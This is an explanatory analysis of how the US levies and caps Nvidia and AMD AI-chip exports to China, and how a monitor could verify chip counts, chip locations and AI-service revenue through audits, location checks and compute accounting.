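The United States has tried two ways of taking a share of what Nvidia and AMD earn from selling AI chips to China. It first asked for a percentage of revenue, like the 15% levy in the example, and then switched to a tariff. It also limits how many chips can go to China. Each measure depends on different figures, and the companies keep most of the records behind those figures.

### From a share of revenue to a tariff

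According to Mint's *US Democrats probe Nvidia’s China chip sales deal with Trump admin*, the US government agreed in August 2025 to license Nvidia and AMD to export chips to China if the two companies paid it 15% of what they earned there. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief said that no regulatory document required the payment. Outsiders therefore had no published revenue base to check the payment against. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval* describes Nvidia's 15% as a share of revenue from only the H20 chip. If Nvidia had sold China $4 billion of H20s and $1 billion of other chips, it would have owed $600 million on H20 revenue or $750 million on all chip revenue.

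In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China on different terms. Two senior Democrats, Representative Richard Neal and Senator Ron Wyden, describe them in a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published in November. Nvidia sends the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive, and the Commerce Department licenses their export to China. The tariff began in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president act against imports that threaten national security.

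Collecting the tariff at the border removes much of the problem of incomplete sales records for chips that take this route. If Nvidia left a sale out of its ledger, the tariff on those chips would still be due. To calculate it, officials need to know what is in each shipment, how many chips it contains and what they are worth, but they no longer need a full list of Chinese sales.

The value is the easiest of these to understate. US customs law generally starts from the price paid when goods are sold for export to the United States, but a chip may be sold several times. Suppose a manufacturer charges the chip's designer $5,000 and the designer charges a Chinese buyer $20,000. A 25% tariff would be $5,000 on the second price but only $1,250 on the first, so the government could collect all the tariff due and still receive only 6.25% of what the Chinese buyer pays. The designer could also move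 part of the price into software or support, so customs would need evidence of everything the Chinese buyer paid.

If the tariff exempts chips meant for American data centres, an importer could declare that use and later export the chips to China. Customs could catch this by checking that the serial number of every chip leaving for China matches an import entry on which someone paid the tariff.

The tariff doesn't apply to chips that never enter the United States. A smuggler who buys servers in Southeast Asia and takes them to China files no US import entry, so the customs total can be accurate for the legal route and still omit all the illegal sales.

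Neal and Wyden argue that the arrangement appears to be a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids, because the government is charging for chips on their way to China. They have begun an inquiry but have not sued. On 12 November 2026, they asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records on the tariff, Nvidia's licence applications and its communications with the company. IBTimes UK reports that they cannot compel testimony until January, when they are due to become committee chairs. A monitor could also check Nvidia's ledger against the buyers and quantities in the licence applications.

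### What exporters certify and laboratories test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, set the terms for exporting the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before the rule took effect on 15 January, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China. It now decides case by case. The rule covers chips below set limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power based on the speed of a chip's calculations and the length of the numbers it works with. The TPP limit is 21,000, and an H200 has about 16,000.

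The softer policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else, which gives sellers a strong reason to send their chips through American ports. A legal shipment should then leave an import entry, a laboratory certificate, a licence and an electronic export declaration. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS and customs can see the export declarations but the public can't. A monitor would need the government's help to compare the quantities in all four records.

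Each applicant has to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how many units of the chip it has shipped for use in the United States. It also has to certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, and that no military user will receive the chips or get remote access to them. The Chinese buyer has to describe its security and how it screens its own customers. Nearly all this information comes from the seller or the buyer. In the rule, BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" using any methods it considers appropriate, but it doesn't commit to a schedule.

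The laboratory tests are more independent. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee, must review every shipment before export. It may test a representative sample, but it must choose the chips itself.

The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application describes. The rule doesn't require it to count them, record their serial numbers, check the price or visit the buyer. If BIS required laboratories to record serial numbers, it would have an independent list of every chip exported legally. The exporter also appears to choose the laboratory, which could make the laboratory reluctant to report a failure, as Gujarat's pollution auditors were when they were hired by the plants they audited. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, but the rule doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the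 tests.

### Two counts behind the 50% cap

An applicant must also show that exports of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The introduction to the rule describes this as a share of the product shipped, while the binding text compares total TPP. The two measures are equivalent for a single model with fixed specifications. The U.S. total counts shipments from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the application date, so the limit rises as U.S. sales grow.

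A company could exceed the cap unnoticed by undercounting its Chinese shipments or by overcounting its American ones. Suppose it has really shipped one million chips to American users, which allows 500,000 exports. If it overstates the American figure by 10%, the limit becomes:

1,100,000 × 0.50 = 550,000

That permits 50,000 more exports, the same number as it would gain by hiding 50,000 Chinese shipments.

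The monitor needs to test the Chinese figure for completeness and the American figure for occurrence, which is easier to test. In the example, about 9% of the American entries (100,000 of 1.1 million) are false, so a random sample of 32 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

A false entry may have a real invoice and a real delivery behind it. The company might count chips that an American firm bought for a data centre in Malaysia, or chips that a distributor in Texas later exported. It might also count a replacement chip without subtracting the one that failed. The monitor therefore has to find the chip itself and confirm that it is in use in the United States.

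BIS also has to decide whether to count exports that it has approved but that haven't shipped yet. Suppose the company has shipped 300,000 chips to China, holds unused licences for 150,000 more and applies to export another 100,000. The past shipments and the new application total 400,000, which is within the limit of 500,000, but including the unused licences raises the total to 550,000.

Approvals are a poor guide to how many chips are in China. A buyer may cancel an order after BIS approves it, and chips that do ship may stay in a warehouse or move to another company. The address on the licence may not show where the chips are either. Senate Finance Committee documents cite a New York Times report that the Commerce Department approved sales to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. The monitor should keep separate totals for chips approved, shipped and installed.

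### Which sales count as sales to China

The Chinese total also depends on what counts as a sale to China. The table shows four invented orders totaling 75,000 chips.

| Order | Chips | Billed in | Buyer's headquarters | Installed in | Company that uses the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese firm buys through its Singapore office | 40,000 | Singapore | China | Malaysia | Chinese |
| A Singaporean firm buys chips and rents them out | 20,000 | Singapore | Singapore | Malaysia | Chinese |
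| An American manufacturer equips its Shanghai factory | 10,000 | China | United States | China | American |
| A Malaysian reseller sells to smugglers | 5,000 | Malaysia | Malaysia | China | Chinese |

The number of chips sold to China is 10,000 counted by billing address, 40,000 by headquarters, 15,000 by where the chips are installed, and 65,000 by the nationality of the company using them. At $20,000 a chip, sales to China were between $200 million and $1.3 billion, so a 15% levy would raise between $30 million and $195 million. Only the fourth order involves smuggling.

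US policy uses more than one of these definitions. The cap counts exports to China and Macau, which is close to counting chips by where they are installed. Licensing also depends on where the buyer is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 under which a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. (D:5 is BIS's label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) A rule from November 2026 adds a test based on who uses the computing power.

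A chip seller always knows the billing address and can usually find out where the buyer is headquartered, but it may not know where the chips end up, especially if it sells through others. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market in which Nvidia sells to server builders and a few large distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does later unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips, though it can't deliberately avoid finding out. Nvidia's count of Chinese sales could therefore be honest and still miss every chip that a reseller passed on to China.

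### Nvidia's change of reporting basis

A company's revenue by country can depend heavily on how it defines the location of a sale. In its accounts for the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia sorted revenue by customers' billing location and reported about $23.6 billion from Singapore, 18% of its total. It said that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that its products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". Goods shipped to Singapore made up less than 2% of total revenue. Nvidia must therefore have shipped at least $21 billion of the goods it billed there to other countries, but its table of revenue by country did not show which ones.

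In the third quarter of the following financial year, Nvidia began to sort revenue by where customers are headquartered. Its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026 described this as "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue" and restated the earlier figures to match, and Singapore no longer had its own line.

In a letter of 2 December 2026, the top Democrats on the Senate's finance and banking committees asked Nvidia to explain the change (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They questioned whether the company wanted to hide its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation. They also cited a New York Times report that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia had until 14 December to reply.

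The timing is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a motive. Reporting revenue by headquarters is sensible for a company whose licences depend on headquarters, and the change moved revenue between countries without altering the total. But readers lost the one figure that showed how much business passed through Singapore. Neither version shows how many chips are in China or can be used to check the cap.

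A monitor should ask for a file that lists every sale with its billing address, the buyer's headquarters, the delivery address and the final user, if known. The total has to be the same whichever column the monitor groups sales by, and the file would show which sales were moved out of the Singapore revenue line.

The senators also want to know what Nvidia told the tax authorities. Large multinationals file a report with the IRS that breaks down their revenue, profit and tax by country. This could reveal inconsistencies, but the figures are grouped by where a company's subsidiaries are located rather than where its customers are. Revenue that an American subsidiary earned from a Chinese buyer would appear under the United States.

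### What the figures on Megaspeed measure

Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of advanced AI chips from Nvidia between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that the senators cite. The New York Times got a smaller figure from trade records. IBTimes UK reports that these records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought at least $4.8 billion of Nvidia-based equipment between June 2024 and February 2026.

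The $7 billion difference isn't evidence of missing sales, because one figure covers the group and the other a single subsidiary, over different periods. The trade records also give only a minimum, and they count equipment that contains Nvidia's chips but may come from a server builder. A monitor would need a list of serial numbers for each purchase to reconcile the two figures.

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 17 November. According to MeriTalk's summary, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into suspected diversion and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took over a criminal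 investigation.

Megaspeed denies illegally transferring chips to China, and Nvidia says that its customers receive no national security information. The public evidence doesn't show that Nvidia left any sale to Megaspeed out of its revenue. The dispute is about where the chips went after the sale, which Nvidia's sales records can't show even if they are complete. The investigators had to ask Nvidia for those records about a year after opening the case, so they evidently had no full list of their own.

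### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since required more records from the countries where chips might change hands on the way to China. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian distributor that sells to a Malaysian reseller may need a licence too.

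The licence requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the transaction. These reports are due monthly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). In principle, BIS will then have either a licence or a report for every legal shipment of these chips to the five countries.

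The rule also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 750 H200s. Its record-keeping expectations are more useful for verifying sales. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

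All of these records come from sellers and their customers, so BIS still needs an outside source to find omissions. Malaysia may supply one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres there will have to disclose their electricity use and their imports of graphics processors (the type of chip that most AI systems run on). BIS could compare the imports with the exporters' reports and with the electricity use. Suppose a data centre needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. If it declared 10,000 chips, it should draw about 15 megawatts, so a meter reading of 22 megawatts would need explaining. But idle chips use less power, so a normal reading wouldn't prove that the data centre had declared all its chips.

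### From silicon wafers to serial numbers

A monitor can draw up a stock balance more easily for advanced AI chips than for most goods because few companies can manufacture them. A foundry makes many chips at once on a silicon wafer. A packaging firm then joins the good ones to memory and seals each into a finished unit. If the monitor starts from the launch of a new chip model, the opening stock is zero.

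Suppose a designer has used 40,000 wafers since the launch, each with room for 60 chips.

| Step | Chips | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|
| Places for chips on 40,000 wafers | 2,400,000 | Foundry |
| Chips that work (80%) | 1,920,000 | Foundry or testing firm |
| Good chips not yet packaged | −70,000 | Packaging firm |
| Chips ruined in packaging (2%) | −37,000 | Packaging firm |
| Finished chips still in stock | −43,000 | Designer and its warehouses |
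| Chips scrapped or used for testing | −20,000 | Designer |
| Chips that must have been delivered | 1,750,000 | |

The designer reports one million deliveries in the United States, 300,000 in China and 400,000 elsewhere, a total of 1.7 million. That leaves 50,000 chips unexplained.

The weakest figure in the table is the 80% yield, the share of chips that work. A true yield of 79% would mean 24,000 fewer good chips and close almost half of the gap, and a yield of 78% would close nearly all of it. The monitor can avoid relying on this figure by starting with the packaging firm's count of 1,813,000 finished chips and checking that count against memory deliveries from a separate supplier. If each chip needs six stacks of memory, 50,000 hidden chips would have required 300,000 stacks.

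A monitor could accept a gap of 50,000 chips when checking only the cap, but not when checking payments. With one million American deliveries, the cap is 500,000. Even if all the missing chips were in China, the total there would be 350,000, well within the cap. But at $20,000 each, the missing chips would be worth $1 billion, and the tariff on them would have been $250 million.

The balance can't show whether the designer has listed its deliveries under the right country. If 100,000 of the chips it lists as American were really in China, the total would still be 1.7 million and the gap would still be 50,000. The true split would be 900,000 in the United States and 400,000 in China, so the cap would be 450,000. By its own figures, the designer could export another 200,000 chips, but the cap would allow only 50,000 more.

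To check the split, the monitor has to follow individual chips. It gets the serial numbers of finished chips from the packaging firm, and server builders record which chip went into which server. Customs entries may count servers rather than chips, so 300,000 chips could appear as 37,500 servers with eight chips each. The monitor can use the server builders' records to convert between the two counts. Data centres report which serial numbers they have installed.

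Suppose the operators outside the United States and China report that, of their 400,000 chips, 380,000 are installed, 12,000 are in storage and 3,000 were returned as faulty. The other 5,000 are missing, and the monitor knows each one's serial number and which company last had it. If one serial number turns up in two data centres, someone has probably copied a label.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already collects some information about chip production. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the rules for foundries and packaging firms. Avellar and Grunewald note that foundries must send BIS quarterly reports with background information on some of the companies whose chips they make. The November 2026 rule leaves foundries fewer grounds for treating an advanced chip as outside the controls. These measures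 mainly help BIS identify who is ordering chips. For a full reconciliation, it would also need wafer counts, finished-unit counts and serial numbers, which foundries and designers treat as commercial secrets.

### Checking that the chips are where the records put them

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods of verifying compliance with chip export controls. Each method could be ready within about a year. The ratings below for six location checks are their own judgements, so a "high" doesn't correspond to a measured detection rate.

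| Check | How it works | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Follow a sample of chips through shipping and delivery records | Low |
| On-site inspection | Visit the data centre and check serial numbers | High |
| Fixed cameras | Watch the equipment remotely | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | Tell staff with a camera where to go and what to show | Medium |
| Random return request | Ask the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High |
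| Signal delay | Time how long a chip takes to answer a distant server | High |

Documents rate lowest because companies can forge them or hide behind obscure ownership structures. Avellar and Grunewald think checking them would mostly work against offenders of low to moderate sophistication, and would mainly confirm that American companies aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

Inspectors who visit a data centre need to know what should be there. BIS has the quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments and don't show what a site holds today. Most owners don't have to keep an inventory for BIS. An inspector could find 8,000 real chips without knowing that the owner had bought 10,000.

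A label also doesn't prove that a chip is present. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included setting out non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. The allegations have not been proven in court, but they show why Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and suggest following up with a cryptographic test, in which a chip that is switched on proves its identity with a secret key.

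Suppose 1,000 of a site's 10,000 servers are dummies. An inspector who tested whether 30 randomly chosen servers worked would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy, but one who only read labels could check all 10,000 and find nothing wrong.

BIS doesn't have the staff to visit every data centre. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to close the gap entirely. They suggest keeping inspections for high-risk exports and letting accredited private auditors do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet. Cameras would cost less, but a data centre's operator could use AI to generate a false video feed, so the auditor should control the connection and ask staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack.

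Random return requests avoid the need for inspectors to travel. BIS would choose serial numbers from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had sold a chip to a smuggler would struggle to get it back in time. Meeting the deadline wouldn't prove that the owner had kept the chip, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require owners to use an established courier, whose records can show where the parcel was sent from.

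They argue that returns would add little to a data centre's normal work, citing a study of 1,056 graphics processors in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. That depends on the size of the site, because, as with dispatch notes, a sample of about 60 gives a 95% chance of detecting a 5% loss however many chips the site has. At the study's rate, an owner with 100,000 chips already replaces about 450 a year, so 60 more would add little. An owner with 10,000 replaces about 45, so the requests would more than double its replacement work.

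Measuring signal delay is the only one of the six methods that could regularly check nearly every working chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 5 milliseconds after sending its message, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is probably within 500 kilometres.

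Avellar and Grunewald warn that faster connections could make a chip seem closer than it is. But no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Even at that speed, the chip would have to be within 750 kilometres of the server in Singapore, and the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. To fake the chip's reply from China, a smuggler would have to copy its secret key or take control of the server.

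A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one because the network may be busy or someone may have sent the signal by a long route. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a particular server, but not that it is in China. It also doesn't work on chips in transit or storage. If 9,800 of a site's 10,000 chips answer quickly, the monitor has good evidence of where those are and a list of 200 others to check. Some of the 200 may have failed, and an inspection or a return request can establish whether the owner still has them.

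Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a system, and researchers have tested a basic version on its H100 chip. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips but doesn't specify signal delay as the method.

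With reliable location checks, BIS could verify the American side of the cap and find many of the chips that had left their approved sites. It still couldn't use the checks to count sales by final user, because a company in Shanghai may be using a chip in Malaysia that it rents over the internet.

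## Rented computing power and paid access to AI models

The owner of a chip in a data centre can earn money from it for years by renting it out by the hour, or by running an AI model on it and charging customers for the answers. Both kinds of sale are harder to count than sales of the chips themselves. No goods cross a border, so customs has no record. The seller's own system measures the use and writes the bill, so anyone who can edit that system can delete the usage record and the bill together. Unused hours cannot be stored, so a monitor has no closing stock to count at year-end.

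### Units of sale and outside witnesses

Companies that rent out computing power usually charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. AI laboratories charge software developers by the token, a piece of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. Most individuals pay a monthly subscription. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about $3.8 billion in revenue from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

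Different outsiders see different sales.

| Outside party | What it can tell the monitor | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | What it billed customers and passed on to the seller | Sales that the seller made directly |
| App store | Subscriptions and refunds on phones | Subscriptions through the seller's website |
| Card processor | Total card payments | Bank transfers from large customers |
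| Reseller | What it bought and at what price | What other resellers bought |
| Large customer | Its invoices, payments and often its own log of requests | Anyone else's purchases |

Cloud marketplaces matter most for Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* explains. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so a monitor could check almost half of that revenue by asking the three companies.

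The three cloud companies aren't neutral, since they supply Anthropic with computing power and compete with it. Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and owns roughly 9% of it. But to help Anthropic hide a sale, a cloud company would usually have to leave its own fee out of its accounts too. Their answers are therefore better evidence than Anthropic's ledger, though not as good as answers from a company with no ties to Anthropic.

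A few large customers could confirm much of the rest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion of the $33.24 billion total in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The monitor can't add this 25% to the 48%, because some of the five may buy through a cloud marketplace and would be counted twice.

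### Estimating revenue from the number of chips

A capacity check estimates how much the seller could have earned from its chips. Suppose a company rents out 10,000 chips, which are in use 70% of the time, for $2.50 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected revenue is:

10,000 × 8,760 × 0.70 × $2.50 ≈ $153 million

The company reports $110 million. Discounts, free use, extra idle time and the company's own use of the chips have to account for the other $43 million.

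The monitor asks for evidence of each. Suppose the company used a tenth of the 61.3 million busy chip-hours for its own research, which accounts for $15 million. It gave new customers 2 million free hours, worth $5 million. It also rented out 20 million hours on long contracts at $2.00 an hour instead of $2.50, which reduced its revenue by $10 million. About $13 million remains unexplained. Idle time would account for all of it if the chips were in use 64% of the time instead of 70%, but 5.2 million hidden chip-hours would also account for it.

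The check therefore gives only a loose bound on hidden sales. If the standard error is 5 percentage points for the utilisation rate and 10% for the average price, the revenue estimate has a standard error of about 12%, or $19 million. For the monitor to have a 95% chance of noticing hidden sales, with a 5% chance of suspecting an honest company, those sales would have to exceed about $62 million, or 40% of the expected revenue.

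The monitor can improve the estimate by getting the number of chips from the supplier and the prices from customers. It can also compare the claimed use with the electricity meter, but revenue doesn't always depend on use. A customer who reserves 1,000 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip per hour owes $21.9 million even if it never runs anything on them. For contracts like this, the monitor has to count reserved hours, which the meter doesn't measure.

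### Why the estimate is looser for tokens

A chip-hour can produce very different amounts of revenue when the seller charges by the token, because a large model needs more computation per token than a small one and prices vary with the model and type of service. The figures below are invented.

| Use of the chip | Tokens per chip-hour | Price per million tokens | Revenue per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
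| Small model | 20 million | $0.40 | $8 |
| Large model | 2 million | $15.00 | $30 |
| Large model at half price overnight | 2 million | $7.50 | $15 |
| Large model for free users | 2 million | $0 | $0 |

The company's 61.3 million busy chip-hours could bring in $1.8 billion if they all ran the large model at full price, or $490 million if they all ran the small one. To narrow this down, the monitor needs to know how many hours each model ran and for which customers, and it usually has to get that from the seller's usage logs.

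Free use can account for a lot of the difference. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, paid for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI also earns money from advertising on ChatGPT, and a monitor can't calculate how much from the number of tokens.

Anthropic's figures suggest how wrong an estimate could be. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only $2.38 billion of this went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, and at most $640 million on free access.

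Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing also rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A monitor that applied the older ratio to the later quarter's computing bill of about $5.6 billion would have expected about $2.2 billion of revenue. Anthropic reported $11.56 billion, so it could have left out four-fifths of its sales and still passed the check.

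The ratio will keep changing as models change, so a monitor would need new conversion figures for each release. For example, Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of a lower price and better efficiency.

A seller could also misstate how it divided its computing between customers and research. Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of computing and hasn't published how it divides the cost, according to Tom's Hardware. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. A company with a similar ratio could hide roughly $680 million of sales by relabelling $100 million of customer computing as research. That $100 million would be only about 1% of a computing bill the size of Anthropic's. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this.

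### Compute accounting

Researchers have designed a more thorough capacity check for international agreements on AI, meant to show that a country isn't secretly using its chips to train a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could prove this through compute accounting.

The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. A verifier tests the register by re-running parts of some jobs it chooses in a second data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. If the results match, the chips probably did the work that the register describes. The data centre must then show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

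*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds measurements from outside the chips. Power meters can help a verifier estimate how much work the chips did, and so whether the declared jobs add up to that total. Network taps can copy the data that passes between chips for the verifier to compare with the declared jobs. An operator might try to fool these checks with code or data that makes a job look genuine when someone re-runs part of it. The paper lists detecting such tricks as an open problem.

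Checking declared uses of computing power is a separate task from finding undeclared ones, much as auditors test occurrence separately from completeness. Nuclear inspectors face the same two tasks with declared and secret material. A verifier can test declared uses by re-running them. To find undeclared uses, the verifier has to account for all the work at known data centres and also look for hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement.

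Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so a verifier can monitor the supply chain more easily than it can search a whole country. Better distributed training methods will also let many small data centres work as one, so a verifier that looks only for large sites could miss them.

### Applying the method to revenue

Compute accounting would need much smaller margins of error to verify revenue than to rule out a forbidden training run. Suppose a power meter indicates that the 10,000 chips were busy for 61.3 million hours. The register lists 44 million for customers and 12 million for the company's own research, which leaves 5.3 million unexplained. If a forbidden training run would take 20 million chip-hours, the company has shown it didn't do one. But it could have earned about $13 million in those 5.3 million hours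 by renting out the chips, or $159 million by running the large model and charging full price.

The register may also be wrong about who benefited from the work. If the company labels a customer's job as its own research, the verifier can re-run the job and reproduce the recorded result exactly without detecting the false label. To test the label, the monitor has to find out where the instructions came from and who received the results.

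Even a perfect record of chip use doesn't show what the customer paid. Two customers could run identical jobs for the same number of hours, one paying $2.50 an hour and the other paying $1.00 an hour plus a consulting fee to the seller's affiliate. The meter readings and re-runs would look the same for both. The monitor still has to read the contracts, ask the customers what they paid and trace the money to a bank account.

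Compute accounting is more useful for finding customers the seller has left out of the register. If the chips worked 10 million more hours than the register accounts for, the monitor has a reason to investigate, even without knowing any buyer's name.

### What exists and what researchers have only proposed

Some parts of verification need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres and counting chips. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Some security features that could help a chip record its activities are already common.

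Most of the technical system is still a proposal. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that the remaining tasks included designing or finding suitable network taps and power sensors, building trusted data centres for re-running jobs, and developing better ways to predict how much power a given job should use. They expect that operators will probably be able to get around the technical checks until this work makes substantial progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

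Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research. They are more hopeful about a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and save snapshots of its memory. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

A simpler audit could come sooner. As well as location checks on chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to its customers. They rate this audit as moderately effective but relatively invasive, and note that nobody yet uses it to verify export controls. A revenue monitor could use the cloud company's list of which customers had which chips to trace each allocation to an invoice. But because the company keeps the list, the auditor would need to check that it includes every chip.

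### Whether customers can check their token counts

A customer who pays by the token and a monitor both depend on the seller's count of use, but the customer worries that the seller will overstate it and the monitor worries that the seller will understate it.

The customer can see the text it sent and received, but it may not be able to work out the number of tokens, because a model can produce the same word as one token or as several shorter ones. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that a seller can overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model used for the same text, and the customer can't prove otherwise. They proposed charging by the character instead, because customers can count characters themselves.

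*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, proposes that an independent auditor send a series of requests and test whether the reported token counts are consistent with honest reporting. In experiments with openly available models, this method detected dishonest sellers within about 70 answers, with a less than 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one.

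Hidden reasoning is harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and the seller may charge for this text without showing it. If an answer has 500 visible tokens and 4,500 hidden ones, the customer can see only a tenth of what it is paying for. In *CoIn* (2025), Guoheng Sun and colleagues proposed that the seller create a numerical fingerprint of each hidden token and combine the fingerprints in a hash tree. An auditor then checks parts of the tree and tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer, since a seller could otherwise pad it with nonsense. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in their experiments.

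Customers therefore can't do much about hidden tokens without an auditor and a seller that agrees to produce the fingerprints. The experiments measured overcharging, so their detection rates don't apply to sales that a seller hides from a monitor.

### One record for the customer and the monitor

Using the same signed usage record for the customer and the monitor could make it harder for the seller to give them different figures. After each request, the seller's system would record the customer's code, the model, the number of tokens, the price and a serial number. It would sign the record with a secret key and send it to the customer immediately. The seller would also have to include the record in the total it reports to the monitor and give the customer proof that it did.

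Suppose a customer uses 100 million tokens at $10 per million and should pay $1,000. A dishonest seller would like to bill $1,100 and report only $900. Requiring the bill and the report to match would prevent this, but the seller could still bill and report $1,100. At a levy of 15%, it would pay $15 more to the state and keep $85 of the $100 overcharge, so the customer would still need a way to check the token count.

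The record also wouldn't reveal a sale that the seller never signs, unless the customer complains. Subscriptions need a different kind of record, because a subscriber who pays $20 a month owes the same whether they use a thousand tokens or a million. Discounts and refunds at the end of the month can also change the price of earlier use. The seller should therefore sign the invoices too, and the monitor should match them to payments.

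A usage record doesn't need to contain the customer's questions or the model's answers, so the monitor can check revenue without reading private conversations. The technology is fairly ordinary, but the seller would have to let customers and the monitor compare records that only the seller now controls.

### Gross and net revenue

When a company sells through a partner, anyone checking its total revenue first needs to know what counts as revenue. Under accounting rules, a company that controls a service before the customer receives it is the principal and reports the full price as revenue (gross reporting). A company that only arranges the sale is an agent and reports just its fee (net reporting).

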